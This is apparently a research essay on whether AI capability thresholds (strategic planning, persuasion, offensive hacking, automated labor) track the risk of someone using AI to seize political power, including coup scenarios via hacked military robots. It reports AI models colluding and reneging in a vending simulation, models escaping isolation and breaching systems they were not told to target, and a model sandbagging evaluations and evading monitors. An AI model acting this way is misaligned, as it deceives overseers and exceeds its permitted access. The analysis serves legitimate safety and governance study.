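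Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose coups often follow the dismissal of a general. Leaders may dismiss generals because they already fear a coup, so the dismissal might not be the cause. To check, a forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in the dismissal. With ten yes-or-no background factors, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to consider, which is impractical for a person but easy for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test the method, because researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and see what follows.

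Both human and AI forecasters do badly when the subject is AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. It solved one in November. Someone hoping to exploit a capability lead would need to know how long it would last, which is the kind of question forecasters keep getting wrong.

### Simulated businesses and strategy games

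Business simulations test whether a model can both make a plan and carry it out. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent handles stock, prices and daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The headline score is an average over five runs. Each run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026). Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which built the test.

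Andon Labs also has a version in which models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

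This test is closer to politics than a forecasting contest is, because the agents face live opponents with hidden intentions and make and betray alliances. But the betrayals are hard to score. Breaking a pact might have been clever or shortsighted, and the final balance also reflects a year of decisions about stock and pricing. A developer that used the balance as an indicator of strategic planning would mostly be measuring whether the model can run a shop competently.

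Schemes are also easier to carry out in the simulation than in the real world. On a real street, a price-fixing agreement could lead to prosecution, and other shop owners would complain to the city or the press. A plotter has to deal with courts, legislatures and newspapers that notice the plot and respond, sometimes by changing the rules. A simulation of 2,000 turns also doesn't show that a plan would survive a year in which allies lose their nerve and somebody leaks the documents.

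AI planning has looked weaker in strategy games. Epoch AI tested models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game in which players lose cards to fatigue and the day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | about 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models managed only two or three more rounds per day than random play did. They didn't learn the basic tactics for avoiding the game's main form of attack, and they explored too few of their strategic options. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so the numbers may be out of date.

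These results make it doubtful that "strategic planning" is one ability that a single score could track. In the same year, AI forecasters roughly matched professionals, while two leading models played a card game badly. A developer could therefore report a model as above or below the threshold depending on which test it chose, and the person choosing the test may be the one the threshold is supposed to restrain.

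A war game would come closer to testing the real danger. Former officials could play the ministers, judges and generals, and the organizers could vary which side has the better AI. They would then check how much more often a would-be autocrat wins with the better model than when both sides have the same one. This would at least measure a relative advantage, but it would be slow and expensive and would need many games. With 20 games under each condition, a rise in the autocrat's win rate from 50% to 70% could easily be luck. People who know they are in a game may also give in, or hold out, more readily than they would in real life.

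### What a developer would do once a model crossed the line

Suppose a developer had a good test of strategic planning and its model crossed the threshold. The developer would find it harder to block dangerous requests than it would for biological weapons, because dangerous requests for strategic help look like ordinary ones.

| Request | Ordinary purpose | Purpose in a power grab |
|---|---|---|
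| List the powers an agency has never used | A new minister wants to carry out a manifesto | A president wants rules to enforce only against opponents |
| Work out what each legislator wants | A charity is lobbying for a bill | A leader is collecting votes to weaken the courts |
| Design a set of subsidiaries | A company wants to limit its liability | A chief executive wants to hide how much of an industry the company owns |
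| Pick a date for an announcement | A party wants to avoid a busy news week | A president wants to declare an emergency while the legislature is away |

In each row, the model would do nearly the same work for both people. Some of the purposes in the right column may even be lawful. A leader could also spread the work over many requests, none of which would look suspicious.

A filter would therefore produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a million people ask an AI for political advice in a month and ten of them are planning to seize power. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than a thousand for each plotter it caught. The developer would have to refuse many legitimate requests or ignore most of the alarms.

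Davidson and colleagues instead suggest rules for AI's conduct. They would train AI to comply with the law and an organization's procedures, and if possible to follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution it works for. An AI in a ministry would then refuse to work for the minister's party, and an AI in a company would refuse to help executives escape the board's oversight. These rules would stop some flagrant cases but would do less against a leader who weakens the courts through proper legislation, since every order might be legal and within the office's powers.

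Somebody has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases, and that person gains power too. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, other readers may not be able to see what those intentions are. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on a loophole that nobody anticipated. Davidson and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. Their most robust advice is to put a great deal of effort and computing power into searching for edge cases, including absurd ones, and to test both the rules and the models against them.

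The other standard response, restricting access to the model, could easily do harm, because it would leave the developer's leaders with better advice than opposition parties, legislators and journalists could get. People defending an institution need strategic advice too, and Davidson and colleagues point out that AI could forecast the risk of a coup and advise on how to reduce it. They expect no catastrophe from wide access to most of these skills, and recommend sharing them publicly where possible.

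Monitoring is more practical for the few people with unrestricted models than for the public. If thirty people at a company can use such a model, reviewers could read every strategic question they ask, and a few false alarms a week would be manageable. The reviewers would still have to judge whether a chief executive's plan to win over a senator was lobbying or an illegitimate attempt to gain power, and they could hardly judge that freely if they worked for the chief executive.

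## Persuasion as an indicator

Most ways of gaining power involve changing what other people believe or do. Persuasion is easier to test than strategic planning, because researchers can have a model talk to people and measure how their beliefs or behavior change. By 2026 AI was beating expert humans in such tests, but it is far less clear how much political power that gives anyone.

### How persuasion could lead to power

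Persuasion most obviously leads to power through elections. Someone who persuades enough voters gets the legal powers of an office and can use them against courts and rivals. Davidson and colleagues expect that exclusive access to AI would help with the propaganda for this kind of gradual takeover.

A leader can also manage without majority support if the opposition gives up. An AI could tell opponents, one conversation at a time, that the result is already settled or that their allies have quit. The main experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people come to agree with a policy, sign a petition or give money. They don't test whether an AI can talk opponents into staying at home, which might be easier or harder.

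The targets could also be people already in office. If most ministers, legislators and judges got their briefings from one AI system, whoever controlled it could tilt many decisions slightly without winning a public argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it will promote, and would gain influence even if all users had equal access.

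A more speculative route is extreme persuasion, where an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A plotter with such a system might need to reach only a few generals or board members. The other routes require much less persuasive skill, but they require access to many more people or to people who already trust the system.

### What developers and the EU have written down

Google DeepMind has the most explicit threshold for manipulation. It announced the threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the current wording is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified, and if "additional expected harm at severe scale" could reasonably result. The company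 calls this level exploratory. The April revision added lower levels for less severe dangers, but none for manipulation. The framework recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the threshold, partly because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself.

To test a model's ability to manipulate people, Google DeepMind (2026) measures participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns them to an AI instructed to steer them, an AI not explicitly instructed to do so, or a comparison group without AI. It then measures their attitudes again, along with their behavior. It assesses both efficacy (whether the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

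This is a sensible way to study a manipulative chatbot, but the safeguards are designed for a manipulator who is a customer or a thief. For misuse thresholds like this one, the framework requires deployment safeguards only for external releases, not internal use. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. It also says that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than public ones. That is reasonable for weapons, but a private deployment to one political party could be worse than a public release that its opponents could also use.

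OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion failed, though a slow change in public opinion would be hard to fit under the last one. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version as a whole.

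In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back manipulation, covering election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It defines three tiers of severity for each of the other dangers it covers but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework under way in August could change this again.

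OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because the danger of a persuasive model depends heavily on how people use it, which a test before release can't show. But the company would be monitoring its customers, not its own use of the model. A limit on political campaigning by customers also doesn't stop a developer from using its own model to lobby a government.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the broadest definition. Companies that sign it must consider the risk that a model enables someone to distort beliefs or behavior by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which covers ministers and judges as well as voters. The code also treats a model's number of users and how a company distributes it as possible sources of risk, and it mentions concentration of power among the examples companies should draw on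 when looking for further risks. But it leaves each company to define its own risk tiers, so it doesn't supply the threshold that OpenAI's document lacks.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 points toward the model's position in the average condition. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for one model and 52%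 for another.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to provide information raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the instruction to provide information also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction, compared with 78% otherwise.

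The study's results make it hard to set a persuasion threshold that applies when a developer finishes training a model. The researchers estimated that ten times more training computation would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. Whoever controls a model could therefore report a modest score and make the model more persuasive afterwards. The researchers had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat an earlier GPT-4o. Because the method is inexpensive, a lead in this kind of persuasion may be hard to keep.

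Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled human persuaders could. They cite earlier work in which AI shifted voters' preferences, but most previous comparisons between AI and humans had used ordinary online workers as the human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 on offer. The table shows the effects on political attitudes, compared with a neutral chat about another topic.

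| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When limited to human length and speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, but accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

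AI can also get people to act. In the same series, the AI added about 21p, compared with the neutral chat, to what people gave Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity added about 7p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects like nuclear disarmament. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

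In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, which is a problem for attitude tests. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and weak in the second. Providing information about the issue was one of the best of the eight strategies for changing minds, but the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A developer that tested only attitudes could therefore miss a model that was unusually good at getting a leader's existing supporters to demonstrate.

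If the threshold were "more persuasive than human experts", several models would have crossed it by 2026, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and no single company had the ability to itself. Google DeepMind's threshold is stricter because it also requires severe harm, but someone at the company then has to judge how much harm a given score implies.

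### What a few points mean

A ten-point effect is an average change on the agreement scale, not the share of the audience that changed sides. Everyone might have moved ten points, say from 45 to 55, or a tenth of people might have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't move. The number who switch sides depends on how many started near the middle. In the study of expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. Those are large numbers, but they describe opinions minutes after a conversation about a single policy. Voters usually know and care more about a presidential candidate.

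Most of the effect also fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with 2,782 people from the expert study after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

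The change in opinion seems to fade more slowly over time. If it had kept fading at the first month's rate, with about 40% remaining after each month, almost none would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰ is about 0.01%). This comparison is rough because the two follow-ups used different models and issues. A campaign would do best to talk to people just before the vote, or to keep talking to them.

### One campaign or two

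In all these trials, the comparison group heard no persuasion on the issue, and the group that did heard only one side. This is an important difference from real campaigns, which have opponents.

An election has a million voters, and without AI it would end in an exact tie between campaigns A and B. A conversation with an AI raises the chance that a voter supports the campaign running it by 2 percentage points on election day. This is an assumption for the example, since nobody can convert points on an attitude scale directly into votes. If A talks to a random 10% of voters, it gains 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 votes. B loses the same 2,000, so A wins by 4,000. In general, if each campaign reaches a share *r* of the voters and each conversation has effect *e*, A's margin as a share of all votes is:

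**margin = 2 × (*e*ᴬ × *r*ᴬ − *e*ᴮ × *r*ᴮ)**

| Situation | Voters A reaches | Voters B reaches | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both campaigns use the AI equally | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Only A has the AI | 10% | 0% | 4,000 votes |
| Only A has the AI, and A controls a large platform | 50% | 0% | 20,000 votes |
| Both have the AI, but A controls the platform | 50% | 10% | 16,000 votes |

The model is equally persuasive in every row, so a test of persuasion would give the same result each time. Looking only at who has the model can also be misleading. In the last row, B has the same AI as A and still loses badly because A controls the channel.

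A better model does help. If A's AI had an effect of 4 points and B's had 2, and both reached 10% of voters, A would win by 4,000 votes, the same margin as if A's AI had an effect of 2 points and B had no AI. But the experiments found fairly modest differences between good models, while one campaign can easily reach several times as many people as another.

The formula doesn't account for the fact that some voters would hear from both sides, a second conversation might add less than the first, and many people have already made up their minds. A margin of 4,000 is also just 0.4% of the vote, which decides only very close elections.

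### The skeptics' case, and two replies

Good evidence casts doubt on whether any of this will matter much. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate, in an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people. The chatbot was not distinguishably more persuasive. The experiment used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the later results against debaters are probably a better guide to what AI can do now. But a video is closer to what campaigns use, and it can reach millions of people who would never agree to a 14-minute debate.

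The skeptics' best argument is that limited reach constrains persuasion, and the researchers who found the large effects largely accept it. Their participants had signed up for paid surveys. Outside a survey, people ignore messages and platforms block automated accounts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also note that the number of people who see a piece of content tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study, the eight strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that the researchers suspect the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all.

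One reply is that AI reduces the human labor persuasion requires. Human canvassers would need about 23,000 hours to hold 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes, which is more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. An AI could hold many of them at once. Participants in the *Levers* study could also stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet conversations averaged seven exchanges. This weakens the skeptics' argument a little, though people who join paid surveys may be more patient than most.

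The stronger reply is that some companies already have the audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer could try to influence them through the chatbot's answers to their questions, without having to send anyone a message. It would also matter less that persuasive effects fade, since a user who returns each week can hear the same slant again. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this on purpose, and the public might notice if one did. But listeners in the expert study were so bad at spotting false claims that users' suspicions would be a weak safeguard.

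Officials who depend on AI advisers are a smaller audience than the public, with more power per person. If a legislature would split 52 to 48 on a bill, three changed votes reverse the result. Human advisers are biased too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out across a hundred legislators, whereas legislators who all use the same AI system would get the same slant. The system might sway them without arguing for anything, by leaving out an option or describing one risk more vividly than another. Each answer might have too small an effect to count as a "substantial" change in anyone's beliefs, so Google DeepMind's threshold might not apply even if the total effect on policy were large.

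A more useful test for this route would measure slant instead of persuasive skill. Researchers could have a system brief randomly assigned groups on two similar bills, one whose sponsor its developer likes and one whose sponsor it dislikes, then compare how far opinions move. Outsiders could run this test on a public product without the developer's permission, but not on a private version inside a ministry. They might also miss a slant that appeared only on the few questions the system's owner cared about. Researchers would also need to know how many officials use the same system, which is part of the wider problem of measuring who controls AI.

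### How seriously to take extreme persuasion

No AI in these experiments came close to being able to talk anyone into anything. Even in the most persuasive conditions of the *Levers* study, the estimated effect on people who initially disagreed was 26.5 points, on policies where they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. AI beat the debaters because it typed more claims than they could, and this advantage might shrink in speech, where a 294-word reply takes about two minutes.

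Still, the evidence comes from strangers discussing public policy for a few minutes. We can't infer from it what a much more capable system could do to one general over a year, with detailed knowledge of his debts, friendships and fears. The small average effect of tailoring arguments to survey participants therefore isn't much reassurance. It would be reasonable to treat extreme persuasion as unlikely in the near term and to keep checking.

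Testing whether a model could talk officers into betraying their government would be difficult. Researchers can't ethically try this on real officers, and volunteers who know it is an exercise have less to lose by giving in. If a model had this ability, the employees who tested it and decided whether it had crossed the threshold would be among the first people it could persuade.

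## Offensive cyber capability as an indicator of power to seize control

Offensive cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, looks like the best single indicator so far of power to seize control. Researchers can score it more cleanly than a strategy or a change of opinion because a break-in either works or fails. Developers already track it, and eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 survey covered cyberattacks. Hacking could also, in principle, let someone gain control of armed force without winning an election or recruiting allies.

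The scores also change quickly enough to be informative. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, scores on these challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

### A coup through hacked military AI

Anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Davidson and colleagues think hacking could remove this need once militaries have widely deployed robots and drones that fight without human operators. In one of their scenarios, a government restricts the most advanced cyber capabilities to a few senior officials, including the president, while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks many military AI systems at once. He disables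 some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

Several conditions would have to hold for someone to seize power by hacking military systems. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that militaries were already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that their systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. The attacker would also need much better cyber capabilities than everyone else, to find flaws in many systems before anyone fixed them. This would be easier if the systems shared flaws, which could happen if one AI project were so far ahead that its models designed most military systems and reused the same software to save time.

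Shared software flaws could make a takeover much more likely. Suppose a country has five robot fleets and a plotter needs to control at least four. If each fleet has its own software, and the plotter has an independent 30% chance of taking over each one, the plot succeeds about 3% of the time. If all five fleets run the same software, the plotter has a single 30% chance of taking over all of them. A test of the plotter's AI would give the same result in both cases.

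The plotter might not need a whole army. Coups have succeeded with tiny forces when no one else intervened. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. A hacker who could do no more than disable the units likely to intervene might therefore still be very useful to a small group of human soldiers.

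Hacking could also help a coup before any army has robots. In another of the scenarios, officers hack an AI system that most of the military relies on for advice, and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. A head of state might launch a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blame a foreign power and invoke emergency powers.

### The chain from hacking to power

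Breaking into a system is only part of what someone would have to do to hold power. The table divides the path into five links.

| Link | What the attacker achieves | What current thresholds and tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Discovers a flaw | OpenAI's thresholds; counts of newly reported flaws |
| Exploit | Develops a working way to use the flaw | OpenAI's thresholds; most public benchmarks |
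| Gain control | Takes over a machine or network | OpenAI's thresholds, in part; simulated networks, mostly undefended |
| Keep control | Holds on while defenders respond | Very little |
| Obedience | Gets people or armed machines to follow orders | Nothing |

AI can already get through the first three links outside a simulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The breach was serious, but it didn't give anyone political power.

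Keeping control of computers is harder than gaining it, because the victims disconnect machines, restore backups and call in help. Getting people to obey is harder still. Someone who controls a ministry's computers can stop payments and delete records, but the officials can still refuse to cooperate.

A hacked combat robot can't refuse orders the way a person can, so an attacker who gains control of it may also get its obedience. The power someone can gain from a given level of hacking skill therefore depends on how much of the army and the administration is automated. If a country automated its army over five years, a model with the same cyber score would become far more dangerous, and retesting the model would not reveal this.

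### Whom the thresholds are meant to stop

OpenAI has the most detailed cyber thresholds of the three leading developers. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own, as Astra can, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

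OpenAI explains the Critical level partly by the danger of "unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems". Read literally, this phrase could include a president or OpenAI's own chief executive, which is quite close to the route that Davidson and colleagues describe. In practice, OpenAI has concentrated on other culprits. When it placed Astra at the Critical level, it named two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorized actions on its own. The company's Frontier Governance Framework also refers to lower barriers for "malicious actors".

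The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out on August 7, 2026 that Astra was Critical, and in response it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later.

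The Critical rating did lead to safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved copies, tighter access controls and monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

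OpenAI designed this monitoring to catch misaligned models, but it might also catch an executive who told Astra to hack an army, since the monitors look for unauthorized access. However, the people who receive the alert work for the executive. Astra might also be able to hide what it was doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that when testers pushed Astra to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found Astra better behaved in general than its predecessor, but the adversarial tests are relevant here because a plotter inside the company would also be giving it adversarial instructions.

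Google DeepMind treats cyberattacks as a form of misuse, so it applies the same rules to customers and staff as it does for manipulation. These rules are a reasonable safeguard against a criminal customer or a dishonest employee, but not against the people who decide who gets access.

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, and automated research. Anthropic says it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, so it may have cyber thresholds elsewhere. Still, the omission is surprising. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few major technology companies because of the risks of broad access. The policy's changelog doesn't mention a cyber threshold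 at any point after the February rewrite. The restriction therefore seems to have been a judgment call rather than the result of an if-then commitment in the policy.

Anthropic's recommendation about malicious insiders applies only at the threshold for automated research, so a model could be extremely good at hacking without triggering it. States appear under the same threshold, but as thieves or as backers of dangerous users. None of the three companies has a cyber threshold written for a government that might use a model against its own country.

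### How good Mythos Preview and later models are

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also reported that the model often developed exploits that would let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all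 ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview initially failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI later recorded three complete successes in ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

These results cover the early steps in the chain much better than the later ones. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks, which would presumably include an army's.

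Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated the ability to exploit flaws from the ability to find them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Exploitation ability therefore did jump, though the size of the jump is uncertain.

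The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were a lower rate of false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

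The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them affects how useful the model would be to a plotter. Defenders need to find as many flaws as possible and can often fix them without knowing how to exploit them, while an attacker has to turn at least one flaw into a working attack. A model that gets much better at exploiting flaws but not much better at finding them may therefore help attackers more than defenders, although defenders also save time when they can confirm that a flaw is real.

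Later models have continued the trend. On a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, succeeded 36.7% of the time. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 more recent ones. While working on those, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

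A benchmark can't measure a capability lead between two models that both score 100%, even though one may be far better than the other. According to Epoch AI, some observers thought GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview partly because both scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks then available, and partly because some of the tests used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

### Patching and the value of a head start

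Astra crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, and no one used it to seize control of a country. Crossing the threshold may have entirely justified alarm about crime, but it was much less informative about the risk of concentrated power. Strong hacking ability gives its holder little advantage over defenders who have it too, because they can find the same software flaws and fix them.

Imagine that a developer's new model can find and exploit 1,000 flaws in a country's critical systems. Defenders get an equally good model some months later, and from then on fix half of the remaining flaws each month. If the head start is *h* months, the number still open after *t* months is:

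**open flaws = 1,000 × 0.5^(*t* − *h*)**, once *t* is greater than *h*

| Developer's head start | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 125 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 |

The developer's model never changes in this example, so its score on a fixed benchmark wouldn't change anywhere in the table. But after six months, it could exploit 16 flaws if defenders had equal access from the beginning and 1,000 if they were six months behind. In reality, new software would bring new flaws, and some industrial systems would go unpatched for years. A plotter who broke in during the head start might also keep some control after the original flaw was fixed.

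A head start can be good if the right people have it. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. For defenders to benefit, whoever has the best model must tell others about the flaws it finds. OpenAI says it is disclosing the two new flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. Someone plotting to seize control with the same model would keep such flaws secret for later use. Auditors could therefore check how many serious flaws a developer knows about but hasn't reported, and how long it has known about them. This would be more informative about power than another benchmark score, if the developer couldn't hide its records.

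The problem is worse if one company gets far ahead. Cotra worries that society might then have to rely entirely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. Defenders would patch only the flaws that the company's model reported, and would have no comparable model to check whether it had left any out.

To measure this kind of advantage, testers could copy an important system and let defenders repair the copy with the best AI available to outsiders. They could then test whether the developer's internal model can still break into it. The model should find few ways in if rivals are close behind. If it still got in easily, that would be a warning about the power of whoever controls it, whatever its score on a standard benchmark. AISI already plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would be a step toward this test. But militaries may be reluctant to hand over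 copies of their software, and a government agency might not be a reliable tester if the head of the government controlled the model.

### Power without hacking

Even a perfect measure of cyber advantage would miss many ways to gain power. Davidson and colleagues discuss four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and only one depends on hacking. Two others rely on robots that are openly or secretly loyal to one person, and the fourth relies on a private force built in secret. In one scenario, a company becomes rich enough to own a huge base of factories and robots, and when the government tries to break it up, the chief executive uses these to produce an army of small drones.

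Other routes to seizing control don't require military AI. Davidson and colleagues cite research that counted more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They also mention Hungary and Poland among the fairly mature democracies where leaders have weakened the checks on their power from within the political system. AI could help such a leader with legal work and propaganda even if it were very poor at hacking.

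Better cybersecurity could even strengthen a ruler who already has control. If an army's robots obey only the president and nobody can hack them, they are safe from foreign attackers and criminals, but also from anyone at home who might try to stop the president from using them.

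## Automated labor and automated AI research as indicators

Rulers and executives have long needed other people to carry out their orders, which limits their power. Automated labor could end that dependence in armies, ministries and companies, for example by giving a president robots that obey nobody else. AI's ability to do people's jobs is therefore a natural indicator to consider. The most urgent case is AI that does AI research, for which Anthropic already has a threshold.

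### How people stop a leader

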